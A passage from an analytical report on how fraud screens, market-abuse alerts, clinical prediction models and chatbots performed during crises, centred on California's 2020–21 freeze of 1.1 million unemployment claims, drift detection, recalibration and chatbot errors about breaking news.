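*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) describes an August 2020 Bank of England survey of 26 banks that together held around 88% of all UK bank assets. About 35% of them, or about nine banks, reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. Of the 26 banks, 17 were British and nine were foreign banks operating in the UK.

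The survey asked about problems with any existing use of machine learning or data science, not just fraud detection, and it listed "model performance" and "financial crime" separately. The researchers attributed the decline to unemployment and paused mortgage payments, which had forced banks to recalibrate their models. That sounds more like credit scoring than fraud detection. A shorter account, the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), cautions that the answers don't show how important the affected models were to a bank's business. Some of the other 65% may also have had problems they hadn't noticed.

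*Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, gives more direct accounts of fraud. Banks were reporting a sharp rise in fraud by both outsiders and their own staff. The habits of individual and corporate customers had changed so much that detectors relying on past patterns were struggling. This is consistent with the direction shown in the last column of the table, but it doesn't establish how many honest customers had a payment blocked.

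The Bank of England's questionnaire did not ask about false positives. Bholat and colleagues mention a large UK bank that cut its false positives by 70% with machine learning, but this was for detecting money laundering and before the pandemic. A false positive there meant an alert that did not lead the bank to file a report of suspicious activity, so the count depends on staff decisions as well as the software. If staff who are short of time close more alerts without filing a report, false positives rise even though the software is unchanged.

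### Alerts in a market shock

Software that looks for market abuse, such as trading on inside information, has a similar weakness. One simple rule flags anyone who traded a share just before its price jumped. Large jumps are rare on ordinary days and deserve an explanation. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and in April 2025, after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, they were common and most had nothing to do with inside information.

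Suppose a rule flags any share that moves more than 3% in a day, and it covers 1,000 shares whose daily moves each have a standard deviation of about 1%. If the moves follow a normal distribution, the rule flags about three shares a day. If the standard deviation rises to 3%, it flags about 317. Real prices make large moves more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the number on ordinary days would be higher and the increase smaller, but tripling volatility would still multiply the alerts many times over.

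A firm could bring the count back to three by raising the limit from 3% to 9%, but it would then miss someone who bought shares on a tip before company news lifted the price by 5%. A better method is to subtract the whole market's movement from each share's movement before applying the limit. This removes the part of the surge that has a shared cause. It doesn't help with shares that move sharply for separate reasons, such as those of companies that gain or lose from particular tariffs.

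### California freezes 1.1 million claims

The best-documented case of a fraud screen catching honest people during the pandemic comes from California's unemployment benefits. The state's unemployment rate rose from 4.3% in February 2020 to 16.2% in April. In a letter to the state auditor, the Employment Development Department (2021), which pays the benefits, said it had processed 18.8 million claims between March 2020 and January 2021, compared with 3.8 million in 2010, the worst full year of the previous recession.

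In December 2020 the department had Pondera, a Thomson Reuters subsidiary, screen nearly 10 million claims from the pandemic. The department's *Fraud Tools Assessment* lists what the software can look for, including claimants who share a home address, email address or internet address, and claims in the names of dead people. Thomson Reuters describes a product that first checks identities against public and private records and then searches for suspicious patterns. Much of the screening seems to have relied on written rules, as START and SOFA do, rather than a learned model.

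In a recession, honest claimants can easily show some of the signs. Four flatmates who all lose restaurant jobs in one week will file four claims from one address, over one internet connection. The department keeps its rules confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened. *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021), from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the non-partisan body that advises California's legislature, noted that it was unclear what information the state had used.

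The software flagged claims, but the department decided to stop the payments. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), the department stopped payment on 1.1 million claims without telling the claimants beforehand. To restart their benefits, claimants had to prove their identity, mostly through a company called ID.me. The department began sending notices on 6 January 2021.

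Predictably, they all needed the same service at once. ID.me's chief executive told CBS News that verification requests had risen by 300% after the department announced the suspensions on Twitter. ABC10's *EDD verification delayed by long waits for ID.me* describes a woman who had spent 48 hours in an online queue and was afraid to leave the house in case she lost her place. The department extended the deadline for proving identity from 10 to 30 days. As with the stalled taxis in San Francisco, one event sent many requests to one group of people, but here the operator caused the event and could have chosen its date.

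### At most 45% were fraud

Claimants eventually confirmed 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims as legitimate. The screen's PPV for the frozen claims was therefore at most

(1,100,000 − 600,000) / 1,100,000 ≈ 45%

This is an upper limit because it assumes that every claimant who did not prove their identity was a fraudster. The limit fell as more people got through the queue. ABC10's *Deadline passes to verify identity with EDD* gives 387,984 validated claims at the last report before the 15 February 2021 deadline, which would have put the limit at 65%.

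Accounts differ on how many claims the department froze. In January 2021 it put the number at 1.4 million, including over 150,000 that it had flagged for reasons other than identity. If the 600,000 came from that larger group, the limit would be 57%. The later count of 1.1 million is probably the better match, because the 600,000 were people who had passed an identity check. A few of them may still have been ineligible for other reasons, since passing the check does not prove that someone was out of work.

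The remaining 500,000 certainly included criminals. Many had filed in other people's names without their knowledge, and could not easily pass a check that compares a face with an identity document. But honest people might also have failed to respond. KHSU's *Up to one million unemployment claims could face disqualification, EDD says* (2021) reports that about half of the people notified through their online accounts had not opened the message. The Legislative Analyst's Office adds that many claimants had already used up their benefits, so they had little reason to reply, and that others may have given up after trying to send in documents.

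The department's figures for ID.me support this. Between October 2020 and December 2022, about 2.62 million people tried to verify their identity and failed, and the state estimated that it had stopped 2.64 million fraudsters, slightly more than everyone who failed. The Employment Development Department's *Fraud Tools Assessment* (2023) covers the first eleven months of 2023, when 161,044 unemployment claimants failed and the state estimated that 78,247 were fraudsters. So even by the state's count, about half of the people who failed in 2023 were not fraudsters. If the same were true of the 500,000, the PPV of the freeze would have been 23%. The proportion may have been quite different in early 2021, when there was more fraud but also a longer queue.

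The campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center puts the tool's accuracy at 46% in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) to the Federal Trade Commission. That figure is the share of frozen claims that nobody had confirmed as legitimate, which is the upper limit on positive predictive value (PPV), the share of frozen claims that were fraudulent. Accuracy normally means the share of all cases that a system gets right, and by that measure the tool did much better, because it left about nine in ten claims alone. But it screened nearly 10 million claims, so the roughly 6% that it wrongly froze came to 600,000.

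The screen was also probably better than choosing claims at random. The Employment Development Department's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Report* (2021) identifies fraud in just under 10% of the unemployment money paid in 2020, though that is a share of money rather than of claims, so the comparison with the flagged claims is rough. The screen's output could have served as a list of people to ask for more evidence, but it was much weaker grounds for cutting off their income.

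### Claims closed while the post lay unopened

Other anti-fraud checks besides the freeze also stopped honest people's money. The department compared each applicant's details with federal and state records, and it sent about 40% of applications to staff for checking. An application could be sent to staff just because it gave a middle initial where the driving licence had a full middle name. Richardson and Pahlka (2020), in *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations*, a review commissioned by the governor, found that the department was sending staff more claims than they could process, and that the identity checks slowed the service without catching fraud.

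If the records didn't match, the department asked the worker to post further documents. At the time, each of its field offices had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers to its call centres reached a member of staff. Even so, by the end of June 2021 the department had disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, for failure to supply information. In nearly all of these, either the worker had not sent identity documents in time or the department had not been able to process them. Nobody outside the department could tell which had happened. The department also left most of these claims out of its reports to the legislature, where it counted only 705,000 claims as denied or disqualified.

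About 200,000 of the workers appealed, and the appeals board overturned the department's decision in 78% of cases. That is about 156,000 wrong decisions, or nearly 5% of the 3.4 million. As with YouTube's removals, the true share is probably higher, but it can't be estimated from the 78%, because impostors have little to gain from a hearing before a judge and so are probably less likely to appeal.

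According to Government Technology, the reply rate to the department's requests for identity documents fell from about 60% in the first half of 2020 to 15% in July and 9% in August, and the department called this a strong sign of recent fraud. It was probably largely right, since many Californians were receiving its letters addressed to strangers. But an unopened reply looked the same in its records as no reply, so the department could not know how much of the fall was due to fraud until it had opened its post.

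### The state's case

The department had good reason to worry about fraud. In March 2020 the US government created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary benefit for self-employed people and others not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance. Because self-employed people have no employer to report their wages, claimants certified their own earnings. California paid $43 billion under the programme in 2020 and identified $10.5 billion (24%) as fraud. In the regular state programme, where claims can be checked against employers' records, it identified 0.7% as fraud.

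Nancy Farias, the department's director, told lawmakers in 2022 that the state had stopped $120 billion in attempted fraud over two years but failed to stop $20 billion, as KPBS's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny* (2022) reports. She thought it was dangerous to say the fraud was over. Jim Cooper, a state assembly member, said "Extraordinary times call for extraordinary means" in defense of the anti-fraud contracts.

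The estimates of fraud stopped are less reliable than the estimates of fraud paid. In January 2021 the department estimated that it had stopped $7 billion of fraud in 2020, and by that summer its estimate for the same year was "up to $60 billion". A blocked claim is never paid, so its value has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on how long the claimant might have drawn benefits and whether the claim was fraudulent at all. The department credits the Thomson Reuters tool with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020. That is more than the 500,000 left over from the freeze, so it must include other claims. *Unemployment Insurance* (2022), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concludes that fraud was substantial nationwide but that no single measure reliably shows its extent.

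The department also caused some of the alarm itself. The California State Auditor (2021) found that the department had inadvertently removed a safeguard for four months, during which staff paid $1 billion to claimants whose identity was in doubt. It allowed more than 1,700 claims from a single address. It also paid about $810 million to 45,000 people who were in prison. By 2016, 35 other states were comparing claims with prison records to prevent such payments.

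The department also had warnings. In May 2020 a federal inspector told it to expect at least $1.2 billion in fraud, and in July Bank of America, which issued the benefit cards, sent it a list of almost 66,000 suspicious accounts. By the time the department froze the flagged claims in December, it had already paid out $19.5 billion on them. A freeze can save only money that hasn't been paid out, so most of the possible savings were lost before any honest claimants missed a payment.

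### Freeze first or pay first

An office with a list of suspicious claims can stop payment until each claimant proves who they are, or keep paying while it checks. If it keeps paying, it loses money to the fraudulent claims on the list. If it freezes them, honest claimants get their money late. With F fraudulent and H honest claims on the list, a weekly benefit b and a check that takes t weeks:

cost of paying first = F × b × t

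cost of freezing first = H × b × t × k

k is the harm of paying an honest claimant a dollar late, divided by the harm of losing a dollar to a criminal. Freezing is the better choice if F/H is greater than k.

California's average state benefit was about $330 a week. If all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent and still being paid, another four weeks of payments would have cost $660 million. The freeze would have withheld $792 million from the 600,000 honest claimants over the same period. F/H is then 0.83, so freezing was right only if a late dollar did less than 83 cents' worth of harm. If half of the unconfirmed claimants were honest, the figure drops to 29 cents. (Claimants who had used up their benefits neither gain nor lose by a freeze, so they drop out of both sides.)

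People disagree mainly about the value of k. A claimant with savings can wait for a late payment, so k may be close to zero for them. For a claimant who can't pay the rent, it may be above one. An honest claimant who gives up never gets the money. But taxpayers rarely recover money from a criminal who filed from abroad under a false name, and a programme known to be easy to defraud attracts more fraud.

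A crisis changes both sides of the comparison. New money and loose rules bring in more fraud, which raises F. Honest people behave unusually, so more of them end up on the list, which raises H. Late payments also do more harm, because people who have lost their jobs can't easily find new ones and may already have spent their savings. The check takes longer because so many people need it at once. A longer check increases the harm from either choice, but the harm from freezing grows faster, since the fourth week without income is worse than the first. An office that expects a queue at its identity service therefore has less reason to freeze than it would in a quiet month.

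This is also why a bank can reasonably block a card payment on much weaker evidence. If the customer can confirm the payment by text message within a minute, the delay does little harm, while a fraudulent transfer may take the whole sum at once. Blocking may be sensible even at the PPV of 9% in the last column of the invented example, but not if the message goes unanswered and the customer has to phone a call centre as busy as California's.

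Paying first has its own failures, because once the money has gone to the wrong person, a later check can only identify the loss. The temporary federal benefit and Britain's Bounce Back Loans were both designed for speed and put it before checks. The British government guaranteed the whole of each Bounce Back Loan, and lenders did not assess whether the borrower could repay. Businesses made more than 1.6 million applications for these loans between March and October 2020.

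A check before the first payment can be both quicker and safer than a mass freeze later. In an analysis reproduced by the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2022), the Legislative Analyst's Office judged that introducing ID.me checks for new claims was the right decision during the pandemic, because it sped up payments and probably reduced fraud in the federal programmes. For people already receiving benefits, the office recommended giving notice before a freeze and allowing time to respond, which it set at three weeks in its 2021 paper and 30 days in the later one. It also suggested making provisional payments while documents waited for processing.

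Advance notice also warns criminals, but an impostor who can't pass the identity check gains only the payments made during the notice period, a cost already counted above. The case for freezing an account without notice is stronger when a warning would let someone empty it.

The Employment Development Department later suspended tens of thousands of accounts belonging to doctors and other medical providers in its disability insurance programme, and reported that only about 3% of them passed the identity check. Even if some honest providers never replied, this freeze was far easier to defend than the earlier one, in which more than half of the claims proved legitimate. In December 2020, the department could have learned whether the claims it had flagged were mostly fraudulent by first sending identity checks to a few thousand of the claimants, chosen at random, while it continued to pay them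 all.

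## Noticing the change and choosing a response

An identity check can settle a benefit claim within days, but it takes longer to find out whether most AI systems were right. A hospital usually acts on a prediction well before it learns whether the prediction was correct, and in a crisis the emergency may be over by then. The people in charge therefore have to act on weaker signals that arrive sooner.

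### Waiting for outcomes

The Veterans' algorithm predicts who will enter hospital or die within 90 days, so nobody could finish checking a score from 1 March 2020 until 30 May. The US cancer centre whose algorithm began to miss deaths was predicting 180 days ahead, so checking a score from the same date would have taken until late August.

Enough outcomes also have to accumulate. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in PPV from 18% to 14%, about the size of the Veterans' fall. The number of flagged cases with known outcomes that it needs in each period is

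n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.1476 + 0.1204) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,300

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The Veterans Health Administration flags about 550,000 people at a time, so for them only the 90 days matter. The invented hospital, with 170 alerts in an ordinary month, would need nearly eight months of alerts. (If its older records fix the 18% almost exactly, about 700 new cases are enough, which still takes four months.)

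Large falls in accuracy show up much sooner. When the meaning of fever changed in the invented hospital, the PPV dropped from 47% to 27%. By the same formula, detecting a drop of that size takes about 90 flagged patients in each period, which the hospital reaches in nine days. Accuracy is a late signal mainly when the fall is moderate or the outcome takes a long time to arrive.

A crisis can also distort the record of outcomes. *Development and validation of a 30-day mortality index*, a study of US veterans with COVID-19, warns that delays in registering deaths outside hospital could leave some uncounted. If one in five deaths is missing from the data, a true positive predictive value (PPV) of 18% for predicted deaths looks like 14.4%, and the model seems to have got worse even though it hasn't changed.

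Coding changes can have the opposite effect. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues) cites a change in US sepsis codes and payment categories after which hospitals recorded 2.8 times as much severe sepsis practically overnight. The reported death rate among sepsis patients fell at the same time, so hospitals were probably applying the label to milder cases, which would have made a sepsis model appear to improve.

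### Signals that arrive sooner

Tests can detect changes in a model's inputs without data on outcomes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group, and the test that detected the first COVID-19 wave did so only after a delay. When comparing 4,000 earlier images with 4,000 recent ones, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 500 images, it missed even a large rise in the share of men. A small provider may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

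Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often such tests raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Each day for 30 days, Singh drew a batch of records at random from a standard dataset on income and compared it with the whole. One of the tests was the Population Stability Index (PSI), which credit scorers use widely. It sorts an input into bins and adds up the differences between new and old records:

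PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here a is the share of new records that fall in a bin, and e is the share of old records that do. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the PSI exceeds 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of each input between old and new records, and the adversarial test trains a classifier to tell new records from old. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm.

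| Records per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial test | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With ten bins, chance alone produces a population stability index (PSI) of about 9 divided by the number of records. For 50 records that is 0.18, just below the alarm level, and any of the dataset's 14 inputs could set off the alarm. False alarms therefore become more frequent when a crisis keeps patients away. If an emergency department's daily arrivals fall by 42%, from 250 to 145, a PSI monitor like Singh's goes from a false alarm every couple of months to one every two or three days, even if the mix of patients stays the same.

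The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best overall, raising an alarm on up to 90% of days for the largest shift Singh tried. But it raised fewer false alarms than the 1.5 per 30 days expected from a single test with a 5% false alarm rate, so the version Singh ran was probably stricter than its stated setting. Singh also writes that a correction for testing many inputs greatly reduced false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without it.

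Changes are harder to detect in records kept in their true order than in shuffled ones. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set alarm thresholds on shuffled records, then ran the detectors on the same records in their true order. On two real streams the false alarm rate was 68% to 99%, because the data were always changing in ways other than the one under test. Setting the thresholds on records in their true order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed nearly every change.

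*What Changed?* (2026) describes a monitor that reports a change in the inputs separately from a change in what they imply. The monitor made no errors on artificial streams, but each stream contained at most one clean change. The paper warns against repeating a test on every new block of data as if each block were the only one. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate gives about 36 false alarms in two years. If one crisis occurs in that time and sets off one alarm, about 3% of the monitor's alarms are correct.

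Counting alerts takes almost no effort, and it measures the load on staff directly. The count should be relative to the number of patients. In the 24 US hospitals, the share of patients with a sepsis alert began to rise a week before the total did. Counts are useless when a rule flags a fixed share of people, as the Veterans' rule does.

A model can issue more alerts without getting worse at ranking patients by risk. At one of the two German hospitals that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues examined, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021. The rise began before the pandemic, the AUROC stayed near 0.96, and sepsis was equally common in both years. The likely cause was longer patient records. Staff still had reason to complain, because only 1.7% of patients had sepsis. Even a model that caught every case would have had a PPV of at most 14% at the 2018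 alert rate and 10% at the 2021 rate.

Another early signal is a change in which inputs drive the predictions. In Southampton, where the inputs changed before accuracy did, Duckworth and colleagues found that breathing rate became more important in March 2020. It had also become more important in December 2019, perhaps because of seasonal flu, so an automatic monitor might have raised an alarm during an ordinary winter. This signal is useful because it shows which input to investigate.

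*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) reports that hospitals have relied by default on staff complaints to detect problems. It describes complaints as a last resort, because patients may be harmed and users may lose trust before anyone reports a problem. But complaints prompted Michigan's pause, and users can notice that an alert has become useless even when it is accurate. They can't easily notice a missing alert, because, like a doctor at the cancer centre, they have no way to distinguish patients the algorithm has missed from those it has rightly passed over. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem*, a 2026 article on monitoring hospital infections, adds that the absence of an alert can falsely reassure clinicians and lead them to skip their own judgment.

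Hospitals can know about some changes without a detector. A hospital that cancels planned operations knows the same day that its model for predicting surgical deaths will soon be used on a different mix of patients. Davis and colleagues recommend a team that tracks upcoming changes in software and care and works out which models they will affect. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that one such change, the introduction of new diagnosis codes, made models trained on older codes perform worse.

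None of these signals is reliable enough on its own to justify switching a system off, but they are good reasons to investigate. Doctors can detect a fall as large as the one in the fever example by reviewing the records of about 90 randomly chosen flagged patients, instead of waiting for a monthly report.

### Responses that take hours

Pausing the alerts takes minutes and requires no diagnosis of the fault. It is the right choice when

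PPV × benefit of a true alert < cost of checking an alert

In the invented hospital, a true alert has to do enough good to justify about two checks in an ordinary month and nearly four after the meaning of a fever changes. Each check is also harder to justify in a crisis, since the nurse may have to leave someone who is very ill.

While alerts are paused, staff miss the model's true warnings. The hospital can find out how many they missed if the model keeps scoring patients without showing anyone the results. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* suggests running a model silently in this way before a hospital uses it in a new setting. Doing so during a pause also provides the outcomes needed to decide when to turn the alerts back on. Those outcomes are easier to interpret than usual, because no alert has led staff to treat a patient and so prevent the predicted event.

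Raising the threshold helps when alerts surge beyond what staff can check but the scores still rank patients well. In the fever month, staff who check 200 of the 296 alerts in no particular order reach 54 sick patients. If they raise the threshold until only 200 alerts remain, they reach more than 54, provided that low-scoring alerts are more often false. If the fever has made the scores useless for ranking the flagged patients, they still reach 54. Patients below the new threshold also drop out of the queue, so staff won't check them even when they have time. When a system produces too few alerts, as at the cancer centre, staff can lower the threshold instead, but this brings more false alarms.

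Restricting use makes sense when the failure is confined to a group that staff can identify. A hospital could stop showing sepsis scores for patients with COVID-19 and keep them for everyone else. But *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for assessing medical AI, points out that overall figures can hide a failure in one group. Finding that failure takes as many outcomes for that group alone as the calculation above requires for a whole hospital. An institution can also keep a system running but give it less power over people, as California could have done with its fraud screen.

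### Recalibrating and retraining

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities and leaves the model itself alone. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to recent outcomes:

log odds (corrected) = a + b × log odds (original)

When the disease spread in the invented hospital, every patient's odds rose 3.5-fold, so setting b to 1 and a to 1.25 (the natural logarithm of 3.5) corrects all the scores.

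Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, tried this on COVID-19 patients in 12 New York hospitals. They trained models on patients admitted up to late April 2020 and applied them to the 25,677 patients of the next two years. About 77% of the first group survived for 28 days, compared with 89% of the second. Without updates, the main model's predictions were off by 11.9 percentage points on average. The researchers had a program check the latest 2,000 patients each time 500 more arrived, and recalibrate the model whenever the average error exceeded 3 points. This reduced the error to 1.6 points, or 2.1 if the program adjusted only a.

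The AUROC was about 0.76 with or without the updates, so recalibration did not improve the model's ranking. But for a wide range of thresholds, acting on the outdated probabilities would have been worse than the best policy of treating everyone alike without the model, while acting on the corrected ones was generally better. Refitting the whole model gave no clear further gain.

The method needs a lot of patients. Across the 12 hospitals, 2,000 patients took about eight weeks to arrive on average, and the researchers then waited 28 days for the last outcomes. An average-sized hospital would have needed nearly two years to see that many patients on its own. Adjusting only *a* takes fewer patients, so it is more realistic for a small hospital. Levy and colleagues think the extra software is cheap to write, but want a clinician or developer to review the updates periodically.

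Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. The New York results suggest that the kind of shift matters more than its size. The change in survival was large and lasted two years, but recalibration was enough because the models still ranked patients about as well as before.

Retraining is the right response when the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed and the change is likely to last. It requires data on more outcomes than recalibration does, and the new model needs testing before anyone relies on it. Kagerbauer and colleagues tried three ways to build a model of surgical deaths in Munich that would withstand a crisis from the start. They gave older records less weight, trained only on the second half of 2019, or put all numerical inputs on a common scale. None prevented the drop in performance in April 2020.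 The comparison rests on 22 deaths, but the result is plausible because records from before the pandemic don't show what happens during one, however they are weighted, selected or scaled.

Gradual change is easier to handle than a sudden crisis. Each year, the US Veterans hospitals recalibrate the model they use to compare death rates, according to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*. That schedule can keep up with slow changes in coding and treatment, but if a crisis begins in April, a model updated in January isn't due for recalibration until the following January.

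If the definition of the outcome changes, adding new records to the old ones is not enough. Suppose a hospital adopts stricter criteria for sepsis. Its old records still label some patients septic under the looser criteria, and a model trained on both sets learns a blend of the two definitions. The hospital has to relabel the old records, if they contain the necessary measurements, and rebuild the model.

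### A model for the crisis that has just ended

Retraining on crisis data has a built-in delay. Suppose a hospital spends eight weeks collecting cases, four weeks waiting to learn who survived and two weeks testing the new model. If the crisis lasts ten weeks, the new model goes into use a month after conditions have returned to normal. In Munich, the version retrained on the first wave did worse once that wave was over. A retrained model can also become outdated when a crisis changes partway through. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients from before vaccination, which would dangerously overestimate the risk of death once most people were vaccinated.

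Recalibration can go wrong in the same way. Once the disease in the invented hospital recedes, the 3.5-fold correction becomes an error, and a patient whose real risk is 20% gets a score of 47%. The New York program learned from patients who had arrived one to three months earlier, so it must have lagged whenever the death rate changed direction. It still did much better with updates than without them, because the pandemic lasted so long.

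The right response therefore depends largely on how long the crisis will last, which nobody knows at the time. Responses that are easy to reverse are better for this reason, at least in the first weeks. The original Munich model recovered on its own when the usual mix of patients returned. A hospital that does retrain should keep the old model scoring patients in the background, compare the two models on each new batch of outcomes, and decide beforehand what result would make it switch back.

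### Who can switch a system off

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* asks clinicians to report when a model's output no longer fits what they see. A governance committee with clinical and technical members then investigates and can deactivate the model. Reporting has to be easy, and the committee should tell the person who raised a concern what came of it. At the University of Michigan, such a committee, chaired by one of the letter's authors, decided to turn off the sepsis alerts. Davis and colleagues would have data scientists lead the statistical monitoring and updates, while clinicians and IT staff investigate complaints.

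More recent advice adds formal duties. Kolla and colleagues (2025) want regular audits of deployed algorithms and immediate warnings to users when a drop in performance is likely to affect care. *TRIAGE* suggests using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to assign accountability and set triggers for corrective action. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem* calls for dedicated governance teams, but notes that the law is unclear about how developers, hospitals and practitioners share liability for an opaque algorithm's errors. That uncertainty gives each of them a reason to wait for the others to act.

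A committee is well suited to decisions that can wait a few days, such as whether to retrain, but it is too slow for a surge like Waymo's, where 55 minutes passed before the company suspended service. Somebody on duty needs the authority to pause the system. In a hospital, that could be the nurse in charge of the shift. A trigger agreed in advance, such as a number of unanswered alerts, would make the decision easier to take and defend.

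A tired shift leader may silence alerts because they are annoying rather than wrong. A time limit reduces this risk. The pause can expire after a day unless the committee renews it, and the model can keep scoring patients silently in the meantime so that the committee can see which ones the alerts would have caught. Turning the system back on can require more people to agree than turning it off, because by then there is time to consult them.

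Turning a system off is not always safe. A bank that disables its fraud detector lets fraud through, and a robotaxi that stops in the road may block an ambulance. Whoever can turn the system off therefore needs to know what will replace it and who will staff the replacement. The institution also often doesn't control the model. A hospital that buys a sepsis model can usually hide its alerts or change the alert threshold, but it may depend on the developer to recalibrate or retrain the model. If the contract doesn't say how quickly the developer must respond, the hospital may only be able to hide alerts or change the threshold until the crisis ends.

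## How general-purpose models and agents behave in emergencies

Adapting a sepsis or fraud model to a crisis takes weeks of new outcome data and often the developer's help. But the large language models behind today's chatbots can take in a new fact as soon as someone types it, so a hospital could tell one in a single sentence that a new virus causes fever. Many products also let the model search the web or use other software. An agent is a model that uses such tools to carry out a task in several steps.

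Language models also have weaknesses that the older models didn't. Their training data ends at a knowledge cutoff, so they have no information about a later war or flood unless someone describes it or they look it up. They can also make more kinds of errors. A sepsis model can only score a patient's risk too high or too low, while a chatbot can name the wrong city, misread a photograph or give sound advice about the wrong danger. Because millions of people use the same model, many may ask it about the same event within a few hours.

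Companies also change their chatbots from one day to the next. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several chatbots the same questions every day. On several days Claude Sonnet 5 reported a knowledge cutoff of August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its answers changed on exactly those days. A chatbot tested the week before an emergency may therefore differ from the one people use during it.

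### One video, 312 answers

When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, many people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether what they were seeing was real. Grok answers publicly beneath posts, so outsiders could count its mistakes. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by DFRLab, a group that investigates false information online, covers about 450,000 Grok posts in three languages from 12 to 15 June. Nearly 130,000 of them concerned the conflict, and almost half of those were about checking claims.

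An AI-generated video of a ruined airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 answers. Before X attached a correction to the post, 31% of the answers confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% confirmed damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran in different answers, and it described writing that was not in the video.

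If each answer independently had a 34% chance of treating the damage as real, two people who asked would have got conflicting answers about 45% of the time (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). A fixed classifier would have given everyone the same answer, right or wrong. Because Grok's answers vary, one person's answer is of little use in predicting the next person's, and someone who wants the video to be real can keep asking until they get that answer.

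The correction was a community note, which volunteers write and X displays if enough other volunteers rate it helpful. The note first appears in a screenshot from 2:39 PM, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok's answers improved mainly because volunteers had checked the video. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some later answers still called the footage real.

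When people ask Grok to verify a post, it usually answers without the help of a volunteer's note. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined a 10% sample of these requests from January and February 2026. Volunteers wrote at least one note on 15.6% of the 29,294 questioned posts, but only 968 posts (3.3%) had a displayed note. The median note came half an hour after the request, while Grok typically answers within seconds. *Asking Grok* (2026) also reports little overlap between the posts people ask about and those with notes.

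X also doesn't display notes that confirm a post is accurate. Yet when Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. If people doubt a post sharing a genuine evacuation order during a flood, volunteers can write a note confirming the order, but X won't show the note beneath the post.

Accurate news can also mislead a chatbot. In a second case, Grok cited real reports about the strikes from CBS News and other outlets to support a fake video of collapsing buildings. Those reports made such damage more plausible, but they weren't evidence about that video. Grok was more consistent about a written rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. DFRLab found that in more than 170 answers, it maintained that it could not verify the claim.

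Other products also have trouble with images. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes at least ten misleading clips that Google's image search summaries failed to recognise, including clips said to show wars and the Air India crash of June 2025. Full Fact chose clips it already knew were misleading, so its count doesn't give an error rate for images in general.

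### When a chatbot doesn't look it up

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, the magazine Wired asked four AI products about it shortly before 9 AM Eastern time, using the free versions of three of them. ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, both said it hadn't happened.

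Wired attributed the denials to old training data, and the ChatGPT version it used did have a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. But ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, after searching the web. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that the company was very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault lay in how the software decides when to search. This is probably right, although the argument rests on very few answers, and there was far more news to find by the second test.

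Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't search for every question. A sudden event is a hard case for any rule about when to search, because a question about it can look absurd given what the model has learned. Perplexity's answer suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation. The company told Wired that its software had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it. Its filter had the same trouble as banks' fraud detectors in 2020, when honest people also behaved unusually.

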